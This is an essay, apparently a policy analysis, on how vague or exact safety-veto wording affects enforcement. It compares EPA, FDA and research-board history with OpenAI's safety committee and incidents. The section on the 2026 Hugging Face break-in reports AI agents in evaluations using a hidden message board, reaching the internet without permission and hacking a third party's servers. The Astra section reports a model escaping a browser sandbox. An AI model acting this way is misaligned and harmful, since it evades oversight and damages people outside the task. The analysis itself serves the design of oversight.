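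In 1977 Congress made the EPA's mandate somewhat more precise. It named four pollutants and gave the agency one or two years to decide whether each endangered public health, but left the old test in place. By 1990 only two of the four, arsenic and radioactive substances, had limits, and the one for arsenic had taken nine years. That was still a much better rate than the agency managed elsewhere, though Congress presumably picked substances with strong evidence against them. Naming the pollutants seems to have helped, but far less than the whole 1990 package did.

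The later history supports the same conclusion. Eight years after each new standard, the EPA had to check whether the remaining pollution still left an ample margin of safety, the same question it had faced before, but now with a deadline. The agency fell years behind on many of these reviews and often acted only after environmental groups sued. It had also been late with the 1990 standards, but it had finished them. The comparison is imperfect because the standards had already dealt with the largest risks and the reviews were less urgent.

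The 1990 amendments also gave companies a reason to want the EPA to finish its limits. If the agency missed a deadline by 18 months, state officials had to write limits for each plant individually, and companies dreaded a patchwork of local limits. Under the 1970 law, companies had benefited whenever the agency did nothing.

A release committee could use the new test. It could ask whether a model's safeguards are at least as strong as the best that any developer uses on a comparable model, instead of deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Even a timid committee could make that comparison. But it would be of little use if every developer's safeguards were poor, and it would be impossible for the first model with some new ability.

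### "Unreasonable risk" and the asbestos ruling

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is a closer match to the judgement wording. It let the EPA restrict any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Companies were already selling roughly 60,000 chemicals. By 2005, according to GAO, the agency had restricted five chemicals or families of chemicals: PCBs, CFCs in spray cans, dioxin, asbestos and a chromium compound in cooling towers. The PCB restriction was hardly a use of the agency's discretion, since Congress had named PCBs in the Act and ordered their phase-out.

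The EPA made its serious attempt with asbestos. It spent ten years preparing its case, and in 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but the Act allowed only the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. Their main objection was that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without properly examining the options in between, such as warning labels or limits on some uses. The agency needed substantial evidence that each milder option would fail. Banning a dozen products with five milder options each would therefore require 60 comparisons.

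The court also found some of the costs excessive. By the EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or about $43 million to $76 million per life.

For the next 25 years the EPA didn't restrict another existing chemical under that provision. It also struggled to get evidence, because it could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might be harmful or that many people were exposed to it, which is hard to do without tests. New chemicals could go on sale 90 days after the company notified the EPA, unless the agency objected. GAO reported that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA therefore had a harder time stopping a company that hadn't looked for problems with its chemical.

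#### Vagueness or the burden of proof?

Congress reformed the Act in 2016 and kept the phrase "unreasonable risk". It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, though not when choosing a remedy. It also made it easier for the EPA to order testing, and set deadlines for evaluating existing chemicals and regulating the ones that failed. Companies now have to wait for the EPA's decision before making a new chemical.

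By the end of 2024 the agency had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals it evaluated, including the one form of asbestos that American companies still imported. It had also restricted five long-lasting chemicals on which Congress had ordered faster action. Most of the first ten evaluations were late, and companies challenged several of the restrictions in court. Still, the agency restricted as many chemicals from the first ten alone as it had in the Act's first forty years, even though the trigger was just as vague as before.

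The burden of proof was probably the main obstacle to enforcement, but the law's vagueness made that burden heavier. When a power is loosely worded, whoever has the final say decides what it means, and in 1991 that was a sceptical court. Because Congress hadn't defined "unreasonable", the judges could decide how much money was too much to spend on saving a life, and they set a standard that was hard to meet. They would have had much less discretion if Congress had written exposure limits into the Act.

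Management, rather than a court, usually has the final say over a release committee's decisions, but the committee can still face the "least burdensome" problem. OpenAI's request that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) avoid disruptive measures is a mild version of it. An executive who wants to launch can always ask whether the group has considered a filter, a warning or a smaller launch. These are good questions, but if the launch can go ahead before they are answered, the group will often fail to stop it.

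### The committee that asked for more data

The public mandate of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is vague, but the committee does act. It has formally requested two delays, and its other requests have also held up releases. According to a transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, that "in many other times as well" the committee had asked for information or more data, which ended up delaying the model.

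The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. The EPA needed evidence of harm before it could demand such evidence. If a launch has to wait for the committee's final review, the committee can ask a question and delay the launch until the company answers, without having any evidence of harm. This also spares part-time directors the unpleasant task of telling a chief executive that a product is too dangerous.

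Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee and gave no dates, models or reasons. His words could describe a two-day delay to find a missing report or a two-month delay to rebuild a safeguard. The committee might also be asking for data when it ought to refuse, just as bank supervisors preferred informal persuasion to formal orders.

Enforcement might also be weak because the safety body lacks time and staff, however its mandate is worded. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. A committee with no analysts of its own can question the reports it receives, but it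 is much less likely to discover a problem that nobody has reported.

### GPT-4 in India

An earlier safety body missed a launch even though its trigger was fairly clear. OpenAI and Microsoft established a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review models before release. Microsoft said the two companies had together defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. It listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

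In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that Microsoft went ahead without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the magazine that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

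The companies' own accounts give little information. Microsoft said in an earlier statement, quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". That could be true of 2020 but leave out testing in 2022. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw then told The New York Times that GPT-4 wasn't part of the Indian tests. Microsoft did not confirm that it was until after The New Yorker published its investigation in April 2026, more than three years later. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations about Altman's conduct, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman’s ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, but the article gives few details.

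OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when Tasha McCauley, then a board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. How much Altman knew is unclear. According to Madhyamam's summary, nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by reporter Keach Hagey, lists it among the things Altman failed to tell the board. The same account reports that Altman told directors the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one.

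TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's safety teams, testified in May 2026. Campbell said that the model itself didn't pose a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, Musk's company.

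Vague wording doesn't seem to explain any of this. GPT-4 was the kind of model the board existed to review, and "first release" is a clear enough phrase. The problem was that Microsoft already had the model and could deploy it without the board's approval. Although the breach was clear, it didn't lead to quick enforcement because the people who might have objected didn't know about it.

A second dispute about the same board fits the vagueness theory better. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board, according to Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, since Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer argued Altman had released that model without a safety review and told others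 it needed none. When the lawyer told Altman that Murati and other witnesses had accused him of misleading them, he replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

The weakness is clear regardless of who was telling the truth. It can be uncertain whether an upgraded version of a reviewed model counts as a new one, and if the lawyers or the chief executive can decide that it doesn't, the safety body never gets to apply its trigger. If only the board could exempt a model from review, the statement that Murati described would have had no effect.

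### Seven weeks of warnings

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested oversight of OpenAI's internal evaluations rather than of a release decision. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop them. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's technical report.

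| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage weren't aware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
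| 4 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Staff resumed the evaluations |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI hadn't yet connected it to its models |
| 19 July | A new alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began to stop the evaluations, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

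The most revealing decision came on 27 June, when people investigating a monitor's alarm correctly concluded that agents were responsible but let the evaluation continue. The monitor had raised that alarm two weeks before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which would have been useful but later than the alarm people had already investigated.

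We know little about why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had access to OpenAI's offices, but they studied the agents, and their study period began on 26 June, a month after the first warning. The staff may have thought that odd behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability, which would have been an understandable mistake.

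OpenAI partly blames its procedures. It writes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and it has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If staff needed these new rules, the old ones presumably left too much to whoever was on call. The June alert was real, so the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted would have required a pause if someone had classed the alert as severe.

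Classification was a problem more generally. In a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The SSC's remit covers both safety and security, so the label shouldn't affect its authority, but it can affect who responds. A security engineer who finds a crashed server will patch it and restart the work, whereas an alignment researcher who hears that models are secretly cooperating might not restart it.

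#### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July, after the break-in, a spokesperson said OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI has not disclosed the committee's role before the break-in, so it is unknown whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June or asked it about resuming the evaluations in July. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish this information, along with whatever the committee did in response.

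The committee's silence has at least three possible explanations. It may not have known, in which case no wording of its veto would have helped and the company needed a reporting rule. It may have known but doubted that its power over releases covered an internal test, in which case the veto's scope was too vague. Or it may have known, had the power and judged the risk acceptable. A duty to report within a day whenever a model under test reaches the internet without permission would have dealt with the first case. An exact trigger, such as a mandatory stop after any such event, would have dealt with the other two. The company could have written both rules without foreseeing anything about message boards.

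The SSC's mandate may not be to blame. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, and neither company has OpenAI's committee or its agreements with state governments. OpenAI's incident seems to have been the worst, but when companies with different governance have the same kind of failure, it probably has common causes, such as weak controls on internal testing.

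### How much a handful of cases can show

The environmental cases have the advantage of comparing the same agency before and after a change in the law. But a Congress that writes a stricter law probably also wants more enforcement, and it can push for that through budgets and hearings. Some of the rise in enforcement after 1990 and 2016 may be due to this pressure rather than the laws' wording.

The evidence from AI companies is weaker still, and it is skewed. The public knows about the Indian test and the warnings before the Hugging Face incident because of a lawsuit, a magazine investigation and a break-in, which tend to expose failures. If a committee quietly persuaded a team to fix a problem, nobody outside the company would hear of it. Also, no AI company has a safety body with both exact triggers and a long enough record to serve as a comparison.

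In most of the cases, enforcement depended on what happened if nobody acted. Launches at OpenAI seem to wait for the SSC's review, and its questions caused delays. By contrast, the asbestos industry could carry on while the EPA gathered evidence, Microsoft could switch on GPT-4 while the joint board deliberated, and the June evaluation continued unless somebody stopped it. This pattern was found after the fact in a few cases, so it is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the EPA's record changed after 2016 even though the vague phrase stayed the same.

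Some of the missing numbers would be easy to supply, such as how many launches the SSC reviewed. Two formal delays would be 20% of ten launches but only about 3% of sixty. An outsider would still need to know what worried the committee each time and whether the company fixed it before launch.

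## Do broad vetoes overreach?

The committee's two formal delays could also be too many if the models were safe. A safety body overreaches when it blocks releases that were worth making, or when it uses its veto to settle matters outside its purpose, such as the price of a product. Critics of broad powers expect both, because a body that may stop anything "unacceptable" has no written criteria for when it must stop objecting.

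### Who gets the blame

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm and holding back a safe one would do 10. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, blocking it is worthwhile when 1,000p > 10(1 − p), which means p is above about 1%. At 2% the committee should block, although 98 out of 100 such models would have been safe. A blocked model that turns out to be safe is therefore weak evidence of overreach.

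Suppose people blame the reviewer for all of the harm but for only a tenth of the loss from delay. Her own break-even point falls to about 0.1%. She will block a model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, even though the expected harm from releasing it is only 5 units and the expected loss from blocking it is almost 10. This is a natural bias for anyone who guards against disasters, since the victims of a bad approval are easy to find and the people who would have gained from a good one often don't know what they missed.

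A safety body can also be biased toward blocking too little. An employee whose bosses want the launch may feel the full effect of a delay, but only a hundredth of a harm that would fall mostly on strangers. She would then block the launch only if she thought the chance of harm was above 50%. So whether a body blocks too much depends a lot on who can punish it, and a broad veto leaves room for either bias.

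### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, are a good test because they have held a veto under broad criteria for decades. Under federal rules, as set out by the American health system Geisinger, a board can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the risks to participants to be "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits" and to the importance of the knowledge that may result. The board decides how much risk a given benefit justifies.

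Researchers who run a study at many hospitals often have to send the same plan to many review boards, which shows how differently boards treat the same facts. In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020) followed a brain injury study through review at 66 centres in 18 European countries. The study was mainly observational, though it also collected blood samples and brain scans.

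No board rejected the study, but approval took a median of 114 days, with one day in Serbia and Romania and 535 at one British centre. Reviewers in 14 countries classed the study as observational, but those in France and Hungary classed it as interventional, and those in the Netherlands and Serbia as a mix of the two.

Much of the delay seems to have come from duplicated review. The median was 98 days where one national approval covered every hospital, and 189 days where local boards repeated the whole review after a central board had finished. Purely local review was fastest, at 50 days. Countries differ in other ways, so procedure may not explain the whole gap, but the boards all had much the same job and the differences in time are large.

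Some disagreements were about substance. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports that 44 of 60 boards reviewing an international study in poorer countries waived the usual requirement for consent. Boards at hospitals that joined the study had granted the waiver 82% of the time, compared with 47% at hospitals that didn't. Refusing the waiver may have kept some hospitals out, which would make it a veto in practice. Such a refusal may also have been right, since reasonable people disagree about when researchers can do without consent.

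Other boards were quick. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, tracked a study of hospital improvements at 14 American sites, where approval took 14 days on average. The local researchers had taken 45 days to submit the paperwork. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations may have caused that delay. If so, a vague standard can delay applicants more before the review than during it.

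#### What the extra reviews achieved

Slow review could still be worthwhile if it protected people. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* tries to measure this for a study of addiction treatment at eight American medical centres. A university board had already approved the study, but all eight centres insisted on their own full review. The nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages. The additional reviews cost $56,191, or 16.8% of the research grant over that period, and the study's essential procedures did not change substantially.

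This estimate comes from the researchers who had to fill in the forms, and they had reason to be annoyed. It also counts only the additional reviews, so the first one may have been useful. No participant came to harm, but few people would expect harm from an observational study. The better evidence that the additional reviews added little is that 15,000 pages of paperwork led to no important changes in the study.

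They blamed part of the duplication on fear, after several institutions had been penalised in well-publicised cases for mistreating research subjects. This fits the hypothetical reviewer whose break-even point was 0.1%. Each board also expected the final say on details such as the layout of consent forms, so the researchers had to satisfy every board at once.

#### Mission creep

Critics call the wider problem mission creep. They say boards spend their effort on studies that could hardly hurt anyone and often reject proposals unnecessarily, which leaves less time to review risky research. The American Historical Association (2006) reported these criticisms from a paper that came out of a University of Illinois conference. Historians had a stake in the issue because some boards had begun to review oral history interviews.

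One of the critics, the Illinois scholar C. K. Gunsalus, complained that boards too often put "form over substance". According to the University of Illinois, Gunsalus wanted to remove journalism, oral history and English from the boards' jurisdiction, leave surveys to academic departments and deal with misconduct through a complaint system. *IRB "Mission Creep"*, on the website of the computing association USENIX, also argues that some boards act as if they exist to protect their institution from lawsuits.

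Gunsalus also accepted that few people would deny the need for boards in biomedical and behavioural research. Defenders add that boards shouldn't always agree. In *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, Marjorie Speers, who ran the main American accrediting body, distinguishes necessary variation from variation caused by boards not knowing the regulations. For instance, a board at a hospital where many patients speak little English might reasonably ask for a different consent form.

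Research ethics boards didn't choose all of their extra work. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* lists conflicts of interest, environmental impact and medical privacy law among the duties that American boards have acquired on top of weighing risks and benefits. An AI company could expand its safety committee's work in the same way by sending it every awkward question about copyright or politics. The committee would then seem to be overreaching, even though management had chosen to give it those questions.

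The defenders' case is strong for risky medical trials, but it doesn't justify eight reviews of one observational study nearly as well. In the studies described here, the boards overreached mainly by delaying and repeating work. A tighter definition of "reasonable" would have done little to prevent this. A deadline, or a rule that one board's approval is enough, would have helped more.

The federal rules also usefully limit what a board may consider. It should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study, such as effects on public policy. This stops a board from rejecting a study because it dislikes what politicians might do with the results, without narrowing its discretion to judge risks to participants. A release committee couldn't copy that exclusion, because considering long-range effects is a large part of its job. But its charter could name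 other things to exclude, such as a product's commercial prospects.

### A precise rule that blocks too much

Exact rules overreach as well, and drug approval is one of the few areas where anyone has calculated by how much. Before approving a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants a trial that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of passing. (Trial monitoring committees often start from the equivalent 5% standard, which also counts the chance that a useless drug looks harmful.) The same 2.5% limit normally applies whether the disease is mild or fatal.

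Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, ask what figure would harm patients least. They compare the mistake of approving a useless drug that has side effects with the mistake of rejecting a drug that works.

They put both costs on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. A useless drug costs each patient 0.07, based on American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. Rejecting a drug that works costs each patient as much as the disease itself, which they estimate as

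> severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

They also count the harm to trial patients who take a useless drug and to everyone who has to wait for a good one. They assume a 50% chance that the drug works, then look for the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total expected harm.

For a trial of a given size, their cost formula leads to a simple pass mark:

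> z = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

Here z is the pass mark a drug's result must reach, measured in standard errors, and d is a working drug's average result. The terms c₁ and c₂ measure how bad it is to approve a useless drug and to reject a working one, respectively. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark is halfway between a useless drug's average result, 0, and a working drug's, d. If rejecting a working drug is worse, the pass mark falls.

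For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is 0.71, about ten times c₁, and d is 2.83 in the best trial. The pass mark is therefore 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60, far below the usual 1.96. For prostate cancer, c₂ is only 0.05 and d is 4.34, which gives 2.17 + 0.08 = 2.25. (Rounding explains the small differences from the table.)

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the disease | 23,000 | 3.7 million |
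| Severity | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Patients in each group of the best trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best pass mark, in standard errors | 0.59 | 2.25 |
| Chance that a useless drug passes | 27.9% | 1.2% |

The final version of the work, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal false-positive rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer trials and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer trials. By this calculation, the standard 2.5% is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

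The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If only one drug in ten worked, instead of one in two, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer under the formula would be about 8% in a trial of the same size. That is much closer to 2.5%, though still more than three times as high. The model also doesn't include financial costs, including what families would spend on drugs that don't work.

The 60% limit in the sample threshold clause has the same defect, because it ignores who will get the model. Isakov and colleagues would keep numerical limits but vary them with the stakes, so that everyone can see how the regulator weighed the two mistakes. A company could likewise set one limit for public release and a higher one for vetted customers. It would then have to estimate how much harm each kind of release could do, which is much harder than counting deaths from a known disease.

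Regulators seem reluctant to give up the fixed figure. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes the FDA because the first approach it proposed, even in guidance on Bayesian methods, was to calibrate a trial to the conventional error rate. Montazerhodjat and Lo find such caution understandable, because harmful drugs have reached the market even under the present limits. So a precise rule doesn't remove the incentive to block too much, since whoever chooses the number can fear blame as much as a committee with a broad veto.

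### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The most famous use of a broad power at an AI company came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within days. The board's power was broad because it needed no particular finding to remove him, though it was not a veto over a model.

OpenAI's board publicly gave one short reason for firing Sam Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Much more came out under oath in 2026. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the firing, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Click2Houston (2026). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, complained that OpenAI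 had released ChatGPT without first telling the board, California Insider reports.

Altman's dismissal doesn't fit either kind of overreach very well, though many people saw it as a board out of control. Choosing and judging the chief executive is central to a board's job. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, Elon Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was true. The jury later sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk planned to appeal. The verdict was about Musk's claims against them, so it doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

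The reason the decision collapsed matters more for the design of a veto. One explanation is that the board said too little. Employees had only one vague sentence to weigh against what they knew of the chief executive, and the director Tasha McCauley testified that there were reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup". A list of specific incidents might have persuaded some employees.

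It wouldn't have persuaded everyone, though. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He knew the evidence as well as anyone but still signed the letter asking for Altman's return. According to Fortune (2026), he said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

That points to a lack of real authority. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left, according to California Insider. Nadella wanted to protect Microsoft's investment by preventing a collapse. But the offer also meant that Altman and the staff could leave together, which would have left the board in charge of a company with few people.

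Others blame the failure on poor execution. The board acted suddenly, evidently without securing the support it would immediately need from either the staff or Microsoft. Better preparation might have helped, although consulting either of them could have warned Altman and given him time to organise.

All three explanations probably contain some truth, but Sutskever's change of mind makes the lack of real authority the most convincing. More exact grounds for dismissal would have given the board a justification to cite, but employees could still have left. A veto over one release is easier to sustain, because few people would quit over a month's delay. The failure also weakened oversight. McCauley resigned after Altman's return, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked the same kind of safety experience.

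### Have the labs' safety bodies blocked too much?

There seems to be no clear public case of a safety body at an AI company overreaching. The closest thing to direct evidence is Zico Kolter's testimony, reported by Not For Private Gain, that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) faced no pushback when it used its authority.

Kolter's testimony counts against serious overreach, because somebody in a company under so much commercial pressure would probably have objected if the committee had been stopping safe models for weeks at a time. But we would hear the same testimony if the committee had only asked for delays that management could easily accept. Kolter also might not know about complaints that never reached the committee.

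The SSC's scope could still grow in a way that critics of ethics boards would recognise, since Kolter already counts users' mental health as part of it. But the harm to users is real and falls within any ordinary meaning of "safety", so the committee seems to have a wide mandate rather than to be exceeding a narrow one.

Individual decisions are very hard to check. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes this as the company's own choice, so it may not have involved a veto. The public never got to use the model, so they can't tell whether it would have done any damage.

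In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of a model with downloadable weights. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, lists the delay as a "hazard" and not an "incident" in *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), because no harm had occurred. That label would be right whether the delay prevented a disaster or achieved nothing. Because nobody sees the blocked product, a wrong refusal is harder to recognise than a wrong approval, which can eventually harm people.

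A committee could keep better records of whether its holds are useful. Before each hold, it could write down what it suspects and which test would confirm it. Afterwards, it could record whether the test found anything and whether the company changed the model or its safeguards. The eight-centre addiction study would have done very badly on this measure. Even a release committee that does its job well should expect many holds to find nothing. With the invented figures used earlier, a hold is worthwhile at a 1% risk, and 99 out of 100 such holds would find nothing. The committee can reduce the harm from unnecessary holds, without knowing in advance which ones they are, by making all holds shorter. If delay causes most of the harm, cutting a hold from thirty days to three avoids about nine-tenths of it.

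## Which designs cope with capabilities nobody foresaw?

Shorter holds limit the harm from a mistaken veto, but if the mistake is in the wording of the veto clause, the committee will repeat it at the next launch. The wording is more likely to be wrong as the clause ages, because its author knew only the dangers and tests of the time. American food law contains a well-known example.

### A ban with no minimum dose

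In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, under which no food additive can count as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it. Once the FDA accepts that an additive causes cancer, it has to refuse the additive at any dose. Congress passed a matching clause for colourings in 1960.

At first the clause was less strict in practice than it sounds, because chemists in the 1950s could usually detect a residue in food only at around one part in a million. Over the next few decades their instruments became a thousand or more times as sensitive, and laboratories tested many more chemicals on rats. The clause therefore applied to more and more foods, although the food hadn't become more dangerous.

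Regulators tried to allow tiny risks. The FDA wanted to keep two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for use in cosmetics and some drugs. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used the orange dye, the chance of even one extra case would have been about 1%. The same calculation for the red dye gives about 27 extra cases over a lifetime. The red dye's risk was about two thousand times the orange dye's, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* that the clause made no exception for either.

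Pesticides caused the most trouble. Regulators could weigh risks against benefits for residues on raw crops, but residues that became concentrated in processed food counted as additives. A new pesticide with a slight cancer risk could therefore be rejected, while farmers kept using older, more dangerous ones that had reached the market before anyone tested them properly. The EPA, which sets pesticide limits, tried to disregard negligible risks until another appeals court stopped it in 1992.

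Congress took pesticides out of the clause in 1996. The new test, for raw and processed food alike, is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure. Congress combined this standard with some exact instructions. The EPA normally has to add a tenfold safety margin to protect children, and may use a different one only if it has reliable data. Congress also gave the agency ten years to recheck more than 9,000 existing limits, and it finished nearly all of them on time.

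The new test copes much better with progress in chemistry, because detecting a smaller trace no longer decides the outcome. But Congress took 38 years to make the change, and the old clause still applies to colourings and other additives.

In January 2025 the FDA used the colouring clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3 in food and in drugs that people swallow. Two studies had found tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of the dye. The FDA explained that the hormonal process behind these tumours doesn't occur in humans and that the evidence didn't show a risk to people who eat the dye, but the law required it to act anyway. It had known about the tumours in 1990, when it banned the dye in cosmetics, yet it allowed the dye in sweets for another 35 years. Although the rule was mandatory, the FDA applied it to food only after advocacy groups filed a formal petition in 2022.

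The clause still has defenders, who argue that a dye only colours food, so there is little reason to accept even a small chance that the rat studies apply to people. A flat ban also spares the agency from arguing about doses with companies that know more than it does. The ban is reasonable where a harmless substitute is easy to find, but the same rule would sacrifice large benefits if applied to something as useful as an AI model.

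A release veto could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a clause barred any model that had ever deceived a tester, and a model did this on average once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 100 tasks would have about a 1% chance of catching it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, and a test of that size would catch it more than 99% of the time. Companies that tested more thoroughly would therefore be more likely to have their models barred. A limit on the *rate* of deception would avoid this, though somebody would still have to choose the limit.

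### GPT-6 Astra and the missing plan

OpenAI had foreseen dangerous hacking ability. It published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when its models were far below the Critical level (OpenAI, 2023). But by the summer of 2026, it hadn't worked out what to do when a model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It spent the next three and a half weeks gathering evidence. According to OpenAI, the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running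 it.

The threshold clearly affected the company's decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI paused some Astra work at once, and on 18 August it wrote that a significant number of workloads were still waiting. It estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

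However, the threshold probably caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in training to the break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra. The company would have been tightening its security that month anyway.

The framework was much less useful for deciding what to do next. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI set out detailed security practices for models at the High level. For the Critical level, it gave little beyond the instruction to halt and left the rest to a later update. An outsider noted at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the company hadn't yet figured out its response. Sixteen months later it still hadn't, and staff had to work one out in less than four weeks with a new flagship model waiting.

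#### What OpenAI added

Some of the new safeguards applied inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of stored copies of the model and tighter control over who could use them, along with the monitoring behind OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Astra models also had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before employees could use them widely as coding agents.

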